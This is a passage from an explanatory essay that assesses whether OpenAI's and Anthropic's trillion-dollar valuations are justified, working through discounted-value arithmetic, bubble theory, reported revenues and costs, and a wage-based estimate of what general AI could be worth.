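# Are Frontier AI Companies Overvalued or Undervalued? Judging Their Prices If They Reach General AI or Superintelligence

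## What a company's valuation claims, and what makes it a bubble

Frontier AI companies build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The two best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In November 2026, investors valued each at more than a trillion dollars. Some observers call such prices a bubble, while others think they are too low because a leading company might build AI that can do most of the work people are now paid to do. The disagreement is partly about technology and partly about the financial questions of what a price that large represents and how much a share would have to pay its owner to justify it.

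### How a small sale prices a whole company

A company's valuation is the total price of its shares. In a private funding round, the firm sells new shares to a few investors at a negotiated price. Market participants then usually multiply that price by the number of fully diluted shares, which includes the shares already issued and every share that options, notes and grants could create (Law360, 2022). The result is called the post-money valuation. For example, a firm that sells 50 million new shares at $300 each raises $15 billion. If it then has 5 billion fully diluted shares, its valuation is $1.5 trillion, based on a price negotiated for only 1 percent of them.

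This method treats all shares as equal, but shares in private firms usually differ. New investors often negotiate protections that earlier shareholders lack, such as a guaranteed return when the firm goes public. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, used the terms in legal filings to value each class of share at 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The reported valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. If a $1.5 trillion valuation were overstated by 48 percent, the fair value would be about $1.0 trillion. The sample predates the trillion-dollar AI firms, so it shows that headline valuations can be too high but doesn't provide an estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic.

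Investment funds then use the headline price in their own accounts. An earlier version of the same paper, *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2018), describes how the software company AppDynamics sold "Series F" shares in 2015 and promised buyers a 20 percent bonus if the company later listed at a lower price. The asset manager Legg Mason raised the value of its older Series E shares to the Series F price, although the older shares carried no such promise.

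A listed company's valuation is also its share price multiplied by its number of shares, but the price comes from the latest trade on the exchange. Kindleberger's *Anatomy of a Typical Crisis* describes prices rising while newcomers are more eager to buy than existing holders are to sell, and falling when the reverse is true. Only a small part of a large company's shares changes hands on a normal day, so here too a small group of owners sets the price for all the shares.

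On an exchange, pessimists can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back for less. *Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) explains that when investors disagree and pessimists cannot sell short, optimists set the price. Shares in a private firm are very hard to short, so the price in a funding round mostly reflects the opinion of the people most willing to buy. A listing can also change the price because employees and early investors eventually become free to sell, and they then have to find buyers among less enthusiastic investors.

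### From future payments to a price today

What a share is worth to someone who never sells it depends on the money it will pay. Later money is worth less than money now, and investors express the difference as a discount rate, the yearly return they require. At an assumed rate of 10 percent, an investor will pay $100 today for $110 in a year, and only about $39 for $100 in ten years. Adding up every future payment on these terms gives the present value:

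value = D1 / (1 + r) + D2 / (1 + r)² + D3 / (1 + r)³ + …

D1 is next year's payout, D2 is the payout the year after, and r is the discount rate. When payouts are risky, each D is an average over the possible outcomes, and r is higher for risks that investors cannot diversify away. Economists call the total the fundamental value of the share.

If the payout grows at a constant rate g forever, each term equals the one before it multiplied by (1 + g) / (1 + r). The endless sum then shrinks to a short formula, provided that g is below r:

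value = next year's payout / (discount rate − growth rate)

A buyer's yearly return is the payout as a percentage of the price, plus the percentage growth in the share's value. If the buyer requires 10 percent and growth provides 7, the payout has to provide the other 3, so the price is the payout divided by 0.03.

The subtraction in the denominator makes the result very sensitive. Suppose, with all numbers assumed, that a share will pay $10 next year and investors require 10 percent:

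| Growth rate, forever | Value of the share |
|---|---|
| 0% | $100 |
| 3% | $143 |
| 5% | $200 |
| 7% | $333 |
| 8% | $500 |
| 9% | $1,000 |
| 9.5% | $2,000 |

Raising the growth rate from 8 to 9 percent doubles the value, and raising it another half point doubles it again. Nobody can forecast distant growth to within half a point. The value is just as sensitive to the discount rate, but falls as that rate rises. With 8 percent growth, raising the required return from 10 to 11 percent cuts the value from $500 to $333. If growth reaches 10 percent, equal to the original required return, the formula breaks down because the sum never stops rising. No company can outgrow the world economy forever, so analysts use the formula only for a firm's mature years and forecast the years of fast growth one at a time.

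For a young firm, nearly all the value can lie in those mature years. If the same share pays nothing for ten years, then $10 in year eleven, with payments growing 5 percent a year after that, it will be worth $200 at the end of year ten. That is $77 today, all of which depends on events more than a decade away. Wang and Chen (2026) point out in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that this leaves much room for opposite verdicts on a company that develops AI models. It may look cheap to an analyst who expects it to keep a large share of the gains from automating office work, and expensive to one who expects competition to pass those gains to customers.

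### What people mean by a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble in terms of the gap between price and fundamental value. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), a review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, defines it as a price that differs from the discounted value of the dividends an owner can expect. This definition does not require a boom or a crash, or specify why buyers overpay. Some buyers expect too much profit and would keep the share forever. Under Brunnermeier's narrower definition, the price stays above fundamental value because owners believe they can resell at an even higher price, so they need another buyer whatever the company earns.

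Resale can support a high price even when every buyer understands the situation. Split the price into the fundamental value and a bubble part, B. Investors who could earn r elsewhere will hold the share only if they expect the whole price to return r. The payouts and their growth already deliver that return on the fundamental part. The bubble part pays nothing, so its entire return has to come from growth:

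expected B next year = (1 + r) × B today

Blanchard and Watson, in *Bubbles, Rational Expectations and Financial Markets*, studied bubbles of this kind, including one that bursts with a fixed probability each period. Suppose B is $50, investors require a 10 percent annual return, and the bubble has a 20 percent chance of bursting each year. B must then average $55 after one year. Because B falls to zero if the bubble bursts, it must reach $68.75 if the bubble survives, a 37.5 percent rise that compensates investors for the risk of a crash.

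Economic theory puts tight limits on such bubbles. If everyone knows the last date on which a share can trade, the final buyer will pay only for the remaining payouts. The previous buyer knows this and will not overpay either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier buyer. A bubble also cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed all the wealth available to buy it. *Why Bubbles Occur* argues that these limits loosen when traders hold different beliefs, because each may pay more than they think the share is worth in the hope of selling to someone more optimistic. These traders need not be foolish, since people can reasonably start from different opinions about something outside all past experience, such as AI that matches human workers.

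Historians of financial crises use "bubble" to mean a boom, usually funded by borrowing, that ends in a collapse. Kindleberger defines it as a price rise that lasts fifteen to forty months before prices crash. It begins with a displacement, an outside shock such as a major invention, which raises expected profits. Lenders and borrowers both grow more confident, credit expands, and people start buying only because they expect the price to rise. Early owners sell to latecomers. Eventually a bankruptcy or an exposed fraud sets off a rush to sell.

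The theory behind this sequence comes from the economist Hyman Minsky. *The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (Minsky, 1992) sorts borrowers by whether their income covers what they owe. In hedge finance, income covers both interest and repayment. In speculative finance, it covers the interest, but the borrower must take out new loans to repay old ones. In Ponzi finance, it does not cover even the interest, so the borrower has to sell assets or borrow more. Minsky's central claim was that long prosperity moves an economy from hedge finance toward the more fragile forms, even without an outside shock. Frontier AI firms' compute commitments behave much like debt in this scheme, because they bind a firm to pay for chips and data centers in future years whether or not customers arrive.

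A steep rise in prices does not prove a bubble in any of these senses. *Why Bubbles Occur* reports a study by Greenwood and colleagues of 40 cases in which a US industry's shares more than doubled in two years. Prices then fell by at least 40 percent within two years in 21 cases and kept rising in the other 19.

### Why a price looks wrong only against a model

Fundamental value cannot be observed, so anyone who calls a price too high is comparing it with an estimate that may itself be wrong. The economist Eugene Fama made this point about the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices fully reflect available information, when he wrote in *Efficient Capital Markets* (1991) that "market efficiency per se is not testable". Researchers can test it only together with a model of what prices ought to be. If the data don't fit, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong.

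The share from the table shows the difficulty. Suppose it trades at $200 and will pay out $10 next year, and three analysts know the same facts about the company today. The first assumes a 10 percent discount rate and 3 percent growth, values the share at $143, and calls the price 40 percent too high. The second also assumes 3 percent growth but thinks 8 percent is the right return for the risk, values the share at $200, and considers the price fair. The third accepts the 10 percent rate but expects 6 percent growth, values the share at $250, and buys.

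In a 2010 interview that Econlib quotes, Fama called most bubbles "twenty-twenty hindsight", because people are always saying that prices are too high and we remember those who turned out to be right. He has also argued that there is no reliable evidence that price declines are predictable. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, replied that this is not evidence against a rational bubble. In the example with a 20 percent yearly chance of bursting, the expected return is a normal 10 percent every year until the crash, so there is no predictable decline. Engsted's logic is right, so a market can contain a bubble even if no one can reliably profit from knowing about it.

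Some estimates are still better than others despite the joint-test problem. Analysts can check whether the growth someone assumes would require a larger market than exists, or profit margins that no competitive industry has kept. But the problem does mean that calling a company "overvalued" is meaningful only if analysts also state the payouts and discount rate they are assuming. For AI companies, they disagree most about the payouts.

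### General AI, superintelligence and the two positions

Much of that disagreement concerns two possible kinds of AI. General AI, often called AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. General AI would compete for work that employers already buy, so wages give a rough idea of the size of its market. Superintelligence could also do things no one can do now, and their price is harder to estimate because no market for them exists. Both terms describe abilities and leave open who would own the systems, how many firms would have them, and what customers would pay.

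People who think the frontier firms are undervalued don't need to assume that general AI is certain. A share's value is an average over possible outcomes, and one of those outcomes is enormously valuable. If a firm has a one-in-ten chance of proving to be worth twenty times its present price, after discounting, that chance alone is worth twice the price. On this view, comparing a frontier firm's valuation with its current sales is misleading, because the sales come from a product much less valuable than the one the firm is trying to build. Wang and Chen similarly concede that an estimate of fundamental value may leave out growth options, the chance to enter large businesses that do not yet exist.

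The best case for overvaluation is consistent with all of this about the technology. It depends on the capture share, the part of the value a technology creates that its maker keeps as profit. If several firms reach general AI at about the same time, competition may push its price down toward the cost of running it, and most of the gain will go to customers. The one-in-ten chance of a twentyfold outcome would then have to be the chance of both general AI and lasting profits from it, and the profits could be much less likely than general AI itself.

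Investors can lose in other ways while a technology succeeds. The profits may go to companies that do not exist yet. They may also come late. At a 10 percent discount rate, a ten-year delay removes 61 percent of their present value. Or the firm may have to issue new shares to pay for its growth, shrinking early investors' stakes. If its total value doubles from an assumed $1.5 trillion to $3 trillion while its share count also doubles, someone who bought at the start has gained nothing. A buyer who pays $500 for a share worth $200 has overpaid even if the company later meets every expectation behind the $200 value.

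### Frontier firms and their suppliers

Wang and Chen argue for judging each layer of the AI industry separately, because the money comes from different places. Talk of "the AI bubble" usually lumps the frontier firms together with their suppliers. Chip makers already bring in revenue. Nvidia, the leading supplier, had $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, including $75.2 billion from data centers. Its shareholders are at risk if buyers treat a shortage as permanent, or if customers have ordered twice to be sure of delivery.

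Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, have other large businesses to fall back on, but they must earn back what they spend on equipment before it becomes obsolete. Under Wang and Chen's payback condition, yearly AI revenue must cover running costs, depreciation and a return on the capital. An assumed $100 billion of chips that last five years, with a 10 percent cost of capital, would require $30 billion of revenue in the first year on top of running costs, or $43 billion if the chips last only three years. The problem is worse for data-center builders when they take on long-term financing for buildings whose usefulness depends on short-lived chips.

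Frontier firms have fast-growing sales, heavy computing bills and rivals whose models may soon be as good. Their shares can therefore be mispriced in the opposite direction from those of their chip suppliers. If free models caught up with the best paid ones, frontier firms could lose most of their pricing power while cheaper AI raised demand for chips. A way to run models on a tenth of the hardware could instead help frontier firms by cutting their computing bills and hurt chip suppliers by reducing demand. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) tested the share prices of large listed technology and chip companies for explosive growth and found that its timing and strength varied widely even within this group.

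Spending still connects the layers. Frontier firms spend part of the money they raise from investors on cloud services, and cloud companies spend part of that on chips, which chip makers report as revenue. Strong chip sales are therefore weaker evidence of final demand than they appear, to the extent that the money came from AI firms' investors rather than from paying users.

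## What today's prices require the firms to earn

OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $1.25 trillion in thirteen months. In October 2025, current and former employees sold investors $6.6 billion of existing shares at the lower valuation (O'Brien, *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, 2025). In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That figure included the new money, so investors valued the existing business at $730 billion. By late September the company was seeking at least $30 billion more at about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Some investors objected, and OpenAI cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, excluding the new money (Dina, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, 2026). Investors sent the first $11 billion on November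 6, and up to $9 billion more was expected to follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

Someone who owned a share throughout gained less than these figures suggest. OpenAI's valuation rose 71 percent, from $730 billion to $1.25 trillion, but part of that increase comes from the $122 billion of new shares it sold in March. The gain on one share is the rise from the valuation after one round to the valuation before the next. That rise, from $852 billion to $1.25 trillion, is 47 percent, assuming the company issued no other shares in between. Over the whole thirteen months, the price of a share slightly more than doubled, while the headline valuation rose two and a half times.

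Anthropic reached a higher price and then went public. Private investors valued it at $965 billion in May 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong enough that the company sold 1.127 billion at $83. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, which put the company on track for a $2 trillion valuation, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed the next day at $88.91, in a week when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10 percent. At that price, the company's fully diluted value was $1.6 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

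That value implies about 18 billion fully diluted shares. Buyers at $83 valued the company at almost exactly $1.5 trillion, the illustrative price used in the calculations below. The public offer and a $26 billion sale to business partners at the same price together covered about 8 percent of the shares.

### One offer with two valuations

A week before the listing, The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) cited a Reuters calculation that Anthropic would be valued at up to $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, the top of the price range. Reuters counted only the outstanding shares, about 13 billion. At the same price, the 18 billion fully diluted shares are worth $1.4 trillion.

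The larger, fully diluted share count is better for a buyer, because all those shares will eventually have a claim on the profits. It overstates the cost a little, since option holders usually pay something to exercise their options. Mixing the two counts can reverse the ranking of the firms. OpenAI at $1.25 trillion looks more valuable than Anthropic at $1.02 trillion but less valuable than Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI's price came from a private round, so Anthropic's fully diluted $1.4 trillion was the fairer comparison.

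### What Anthropic earns and spends

Anthropic's listing made its accounts public. The table combines figures from Dina's *We must pay Google the difference* (2026) for 2024 and 2025, Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) for the first half of 2026, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) for the latest quarter. Revenue and compute for 2024, and most of the first-quarter row, were calculated by dividing or subtracting reported figures.

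| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Compute spending | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $0.4 billion | −$3.0 billion | about $2.4 billion | about $0.16 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $0.63 |
| First quarter 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | $3.3 billion | about $1.40 |
| Second quarter 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | $5.6 billion | about $2.10 |
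| Third quarter 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

In 2025 Anthropic lost $1.75 on its operations for every dollar of revenue. By the third quarter of 2026 that loss had fallen to about three cents. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and each dollar spent on compute brought in two and a half times as much revenue as a year earlier.

The last quarter was still worse than the one before. Anthropic needed more computing than it had reserved. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than in its multi-year contracts. If that compute had cost 12 percent less, Anthropic would have had no operating loss. It expects to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which accounts for most of its $895 billion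 of spending commitments. The decline in the prices Anthropic charges customers could last longer than its high compute costs. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though total revenue rose by $5.4 billion.

Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating profit, which was $2.5 billion in the third quarter, or 15 percent of revenue, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*. This figure excludes $1.1 billion of pay in shares and about $2 billion for a program that matches employees' charitable donations. The donations may well be unusual, but pay in shares is a real expense, because employees would otherwise want more cash and the new shares shrink everyone else's stake. Excluding only the donations gives a profit of about $1.4 billion,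 or 8 percent of revenue.

How much that margin can rise depends on research spending, which an optimist can treat as an investment that will grow more slowly than sales. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers and most going to research and development. Serving customers therefore cost less than 18 cents in compute per dollar of revenue. But research produces the next model, and customers can leave a firm whose models fall behind. Anthropic could cut research safely only if its rivals slowed down too, or if customers stopped caring which model was best.

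### How annualized revenue misleads

AI firms often report annualized revenue, or "run rate", which is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion gives a run rate of $68 billion, but the company took in about $35 billion in the twelve months to September. A $1.5 trillion valuation is 22 times the run rate and 43 times the revenue of those twelve months.

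For a fast-growing company, the annualized figure is usually the better guide to next year, but it can hide a slowdown. Anthropic announced a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July, according to 鲍's *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If that was July's revenue times twelve, August and September averaged only about 7 percent more than July. Growth after July would be somewhat faster if the run rate was based on only the last few days of the month. Most of the full quarter's 47 percent growth reflected sales gained by the end of July. Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator who analyzed the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth quarter.

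Annualizing also assumes that customers will stay. Many of Anthropic's largest customers have no long-term contracts, and its top five supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of this year's revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its usage rules, so some of those sales should disappear if it enforces the rules.

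Investors had been using an annualized revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI, but in October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's own documents put it at nearly $50 billion for the end of September. AI shares fell sharply, as Wheatley described in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (2026). Nvidia lost about 3 percent that day and Oracle more than 5. 鲍 attributes the gap to accounting. Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI leaves partner sales out. Investors had added partner sales to OpenAI's total to make the two firms comparable, and the adjusted number then circulated as if OpenAI had reported it.

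Whether OpenAI or Anthropic looks cheaper depends on how partner sales are counted. At $1.25 trillion, OpenAI is priced at 25 times its own revenue figure, compared with 22 times for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure includes partner sales, and counting OpenAI's the same way lowers its multiple to 18. Including these sales doesn't change profit, but it lowers the profit margin because revenue then includes the part of customers' payments that partners keep.

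OpenAI has published less about its costs because it has not gone public. Its third-quarter revenue was 77 percent higher than a year earlier, with business customers growing faster than the rest. The company expects to lose about $280 billion in total by 2030, so most of the profits needed to justify its $1.25 trillion valuation would have to come in the 2030s.

### An $80 billion loss without $80 billion of spending

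In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026) reported that most of the loss came from a rise in the value of bonds that investors can convert into shares. Nolan puts that part at $72.4 billion.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion and lets the lenders take 100 million shares instead of repayment. At $100 a share, those shares are worth the same as the loan. If the share price then triples, the lenders can claim shares worth $30 billion. The company records a $20 billion loss because the shares it owes have risen in value, even though it has paid out no cash.

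Other shareholders do bear a cost, since the lenders will get shares for less than they are now worth. But the fully diluted share count already includes those shares, so using that count and also treating the $72.4 billion as lost money counts the same cost twice. Mowshowitz argues that the notes have in effect already been converted and that Anthropic is profitable, because its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the half-year. That figure leaves out pay in shares and spending on equipment. With pay in shares included, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months.

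Similar revaluations distort the net losses for other periods. They account for about $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in 2025 and $94 billion of the $104 billion loss in the first nine months of 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), so operating profit is a better starting point than net loss for judging the price.

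### Working backward from $1.5 trillion

A buyer can turn a price into a target for future profits without forecasting anything. Assume that the firm pays no dividends for ten years and that investors require a 10 percent yearly return. The company must then be worth:

$1.5 trillion × 1.10¹⁰ = $3.9 trillion

Assume also that investors will then pay 25 times yearly profit, and that the firm keeps 25 percent of its revenue as profit after tax:

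profit = $3.9 trillion / 25 = $156 billion a year

revenue = $156 billion / 0.25 = $622 billion a year

Starting from Anthropic's $68 billion, revenue must grow 25 percent a year for ten years. The target rises if the firm issues more shares or investors require a higher return:

| Assumptions | Value in ten years | Yearly profit | Yearly revenue | Revenue growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% return, no new shares | $3.9 trillion | $156 billion | $622 billion | 25% |
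| 10% return, 3% more shares each year | $5.2 trillion | $209 billion | $837 billion | 29% |
| 15% return, no new shares | $6.1 trillion | $243 billion | $971 billion | 30% |
| 15% return, 3% more shares each year | $8.2 trillion | $326 billion | $1.3 trillion | 34% |

If the number of shares grows 3 percent a year, it rises by about a third over the decade, so the whole company must be worth a third more for each share to earn the same return. That growth rate is plausible for firms that need so much money. Anthropic's listing alone created about 1.4 billion new shares, 8 percent of the total. If OpenAI covered its expected $280 billion of losses by selling shares at today's price, its share count would rise 22 percent, about as much as seven years of 3 percent growth. Existing owners need not lose if the firm invests the cash from new shares well, but in these rows the firm needs that cash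 just to reach its target.

An investor might require a 15 percent annual return because the business is unusually risky. The 15 percent rows still assume that buyers in ten years will pay 25 times profit. If the firm pays out all its profit and investors require 10 percent, that multiple implies that profit will grow 6 percent a year forever. If investors still required 15 percent, it would imply 11 percent growth forever, which no company can achieve. So the 15 percent rows only make sense if the firm has become much safer by then.

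Even 6 percent is a lot for a company already making $156 billion a year. The first row would require $1.0 trillion of revenue and 31 percent yearly growth with either a multiple of 15 or a profit margin of 15 percent instead of 25. A 40 percent margin would reduce the required revenue to $389 billion and the growth rate to 19 percent.

A margin of 25 percent after tax requires an operating margin of about 32 percent at the US federal tax rate of 21 percent. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than compute and donations were about a third of revenue. If they stayed at that share, compute would have to fall from 58 percent of revenue to 35 percent, which means earning about $2.90 in revenue per dollar spent on compute, up from $1.72. If other costs fell to a fifth of revenue, $2.10 would be enough, roughly what Anthropic achieved in the second quarter.

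Fast growth in the next year or two could make the target much easier to reach. If Anthropic's annualized revenue doubled in the first year, it would need to grow 18 percent a year for the remaining nine. If it tripled, the required rate would fall to 13 percent. This is the best argument that the price is reasonable, because the company's revenue has recently grown much faster than in either case. But its quarterly growth has fallen from 144 percent to 47 percent, and nobody knows where it will settle.

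By the same method, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation requires it to be worth $3.2 trillion in ten years, with $130 billion of profit on $519 billion of revenue. Its revenue is $50 billion today, so OpenAI, too, would need to grow about 26 percent a year.

The revenue Anthropic needs depends heavily on the price an investor paid. Under the first row's assumptions, it needs about $830 billion to justify the $111.50 opening price, over $200 billion more than to justify the $83 offer price. The research firm New Constructs valued Anthropic at only about $150 billion, according to 鲍. Under the same assumptions, that valuation implies revenue of $62 billion in ten years, slightly less than Anthropic's current annualized revenue. Someone defending that estimate would have to expect either no growth for a decade or growth with very little profit.

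### Comparing the target with existing companies

A few companies already make profits of this size. The figures below come from their annual reports for financial years that ended between June 2025 and January 2026:

| Company | Revenue | Profit after tax | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $403 billion | $132 billion | 33% |
| Nvidia | $216 billion | $120 billion | 56% |
| Apple | $416 billion | $112 billion | 27% |
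| Microsoft | $282 billion | $102 billion | 36% |
| Amazon | $717 billion | $78 billion | 11% |

None of them made $156 billion in those years, but Nvidia has grown since. Its revenue in the following quarter was $81.6 billion, and at that rate and the same margin it would earn about $180 billion a year. The target is also in future dollars, and with an assumed 2.5 percent inflation, $156 billion in ten years buys what $122 billion buys today, slightly more than Nvidia's profit in the table. So the price requires Anthropic to become about as profitable as the most profitable technology companies were in 2025.

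The required growth is rarer. The next table starts each company in the year when its revenue was close to Anthropic's current $68 billion and follows it for ten years, again using annual reports:

| Company | Starting revenue | Revenue ten years later | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, from 2012 | $61 billion | $514 billion | 24% |
| Alphabet, from 2014 | $66 billion | $350 billion | 18% |
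| Apple, from 2010 | $65 billion | $275 billion | 15% |
| Microsoft, from 2010 | $63 billion | $143 billion | 9% |

Only Amazon came close to 25 percent a year. Nvidia's revenue has grown faster, from $61 billion in the year to January 2024 to $216 billion two years later, but that growth could slow over a full ten years. These are also some of the most successful companies in history. A fair sample of companies that reached $60 billion in revenue would include many that hardly grew afterward.

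However, none of the four was growing nearly as fast as Anthropic when it reached this size. Amazon took 18 years to reach $61 billion in revenue, while Anthropic reached a similar annualized figure within six years of its founding. That makes growth of 25 percent a year for ten years more believable than the table alone suggests. But the 30 to 34 percent needed in the 15 percent rows is well beyond what any of the four achieved.

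### Whether ordinary technology success is enough

When frontier firms were worth hundreds of billions of dollars, some commentators argued that their prices did not depend on general AI. Several technology companies were already worth more than a trillion dollars, so OpenAI or Anthropic only had to become another one. Existing AI seemed good enough to disrupt much of the technology industry, which by one estimate could have justified prices up to four times higher.

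By that estimate, OpenAI could have been worth as much as $2 trillion when its price was $500 billion. Today's price of $1.25 trillion is still below that limit, but much closer to it. Only six US companies were worth more than Anthropic at the end of its first week of trading: Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia, Amazon and SpaceX. An investor who bought at a few hundred billion dollars would have made several times their money if the firm joined that group, but a price of $1.5 trillion already includes that gain. To earn 10 percent a year from that price, an investor needs the firm to be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years, or about $3.0 trillion in today's money. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple and Alphabet had all passed $3 trillion by late 2025, so the firm could get there without general AI, but it would have to match the very largest companies.

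It is harder for both firms to do this than for just one. To justify their current prices, they would together need about $285 billion of yearly profit and $1.1 trillion of yearly revenue ten years from now. That revenue is more than half of what Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon took in combined in the years shown above. Some of it could come from those five companies' existing customers, but the five also sell AI and will defend their businesses. An investor can believe one of the two firms will succeed on this scale and still think their combined price is too high.

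Ordinary success may also bring lower profits than the calculation assumes. Alphabet and Microsoft keep about a third of their revenue as profit, partly because serving another customer costs them little. Frontier firms pay for chips and electricity whenever someone uses their models. If Anthropic ended up with Amazon's 11 percent margin, it would need $1.4 trillion of revenue, about twice Amazon's 2025 total, to make a profit of $156 billion.

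Critics of the original argument also expected the frontier firms' valuations to fall sharply if AI stopped improving, because other companies could then build equally good products on similar models. Defenders replied that the firms know best how to get useful work out of their own models, but the critics pointed to coding tools from outside developers that had beaten the firms' own tools on some tests. If the critics are right, existing AI could transform the technology industry while most of the profit goes to startups and established companies. A frontier firm would then need continued progress just to keep its customers, even if it never reached general AI.

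The revenue a firm needs also depends on its odds of success. If ordinary success has an 80 percent chance and the shares are otherwise worthless, a successful firm must reach about $780 billion in yearly revenue to justify a price of $1.5 trillion, assuming the same 10 percent return, multiple and margin as before. At even odds, it must reach about $1.2 trillion, which requires growth of 34 percent a year for a decade. Ordinary success can still justify today's price for one firm, but only for investors who are nearly certain of a result that very few companies have achieved. Less certain investors need some chance of a much larger payoff, and general AI is the most obvious source of one.

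## The case from general AI and superintelligence

OpenAI asked investors to bet on general AI before it had anything to sell. In 2019 Sam Altman, its chief executive, told an audience that the company had no revenue and no idea how it might earn any. He said OpenAI would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. The audience laughed, but Altman insisted that this was the plan.

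Earlier that year OpenAI had limited its first investors' profits to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. Such a cap matters only if investors might otherwise make more. Someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before the cap cost them anything. Over ten years, that is a return of 58 percent a year. OpenAI has since dropped the caps, and it found paying customers without general AI to advise it.

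Philipp Stauffer, a venture capital investor, predicted similarly enormous gains for the whole industry in a Wharton Magazine essay that calls AI "a Big Bang, not a bubble". Stauffer calculates that US venture investors made 16 to 33 times their money on earlier technology, although US productivity grew only 1.5 percent a year between 2002 and 2024. Stauffer expects AI to raise productivity much more, and therefore to bring much larger returns. The multiples are somewhat too high, because Stauffer divides the full $40 trillion value of Nasdaq companies by the money invested but credits only $32 trillion of it to venture-funded firms, which would give 13 to 27 times. The larger problem is that if earlier technology barely raised productivity, investors' returns must have come from something else, such as their companies' power to keep the gains. Stauffer also warns that firms spending extravagantly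 to reach AGI will be vulnerable to cheaper rivals, and so is more optimistic about AI than about the companies building the largest models.

When OpenAI was worth $500 billion, the technology writer M.G. Siegler argued in *AGI or Bust* that the company had raised and promised so much money that it could succeed only by reaching AGI, and that its failure could pull down Nvidia and then the wider stock market. But he also suggested defining AGI as whatever technology creates trillions of dollars in market value, which makes the first claim nearly true by definition. Under the usual definition, the outcomes are less binary, because a firm could become very large without general AI.

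### What a certain winner would be worth

A thought experiment helps separate the technology from the investment. Suppose investors knew that one frontier firm would reach general AI in ten years, before any rival, and later build superintelligence. Many people would at first think $1.5 trillion absurdly cheap for that firm.

Even if a firm reached general AI or superintelligence, its value would depend on what employers paid for the AI's work, how long the firm kept its customers, when the profits came, and whether governments and the firm's charter let shareholders keep them. Anyone who says the firm is worth many trillions is estimating each of these, at least implicitly.

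A frontier AI company with such prospects may sell its shares for so little because it has no other way to pay for compute. If it would be worth $50 trillion with enough chips and almost nothing without them, it should sell shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation to buy the chips. So the sale doesn't show that the company's leaders doubt their own predictions.

### General AI and the world's wages

The wages employers already pay provide a starting point for valuing general AI. All the inputs in this calculation are assumed:

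| Step | Assumed input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| World wages | $60 trillion a year | $60 trillion |
| Part of that work AI could do | 40% | $24 trillion |
| Price of AI compared with the wage | 20% | $4.8 trillion |
| The firm's share of the market | 25% | $1.2 trillion of revenue |
| Profit margin after tax | 30% | $360 billion of profit |
| Multiple of profit that investors pay | 25 | $9 trillion company |
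| Ten-year wait | 10% a year | $3.5 trillion today |

The firm would be worth more than twice the illustrative price of $1.5 trillion.

Published figures support some of these inputs better than others. The International Monetary Fund put world output at about $117 trillion in 2025, and the International Labour Organization estimated that workers receive 52.4 percent of world income. Multiplying the two gives about $61 trillion in labor income, including that of self-employed people.

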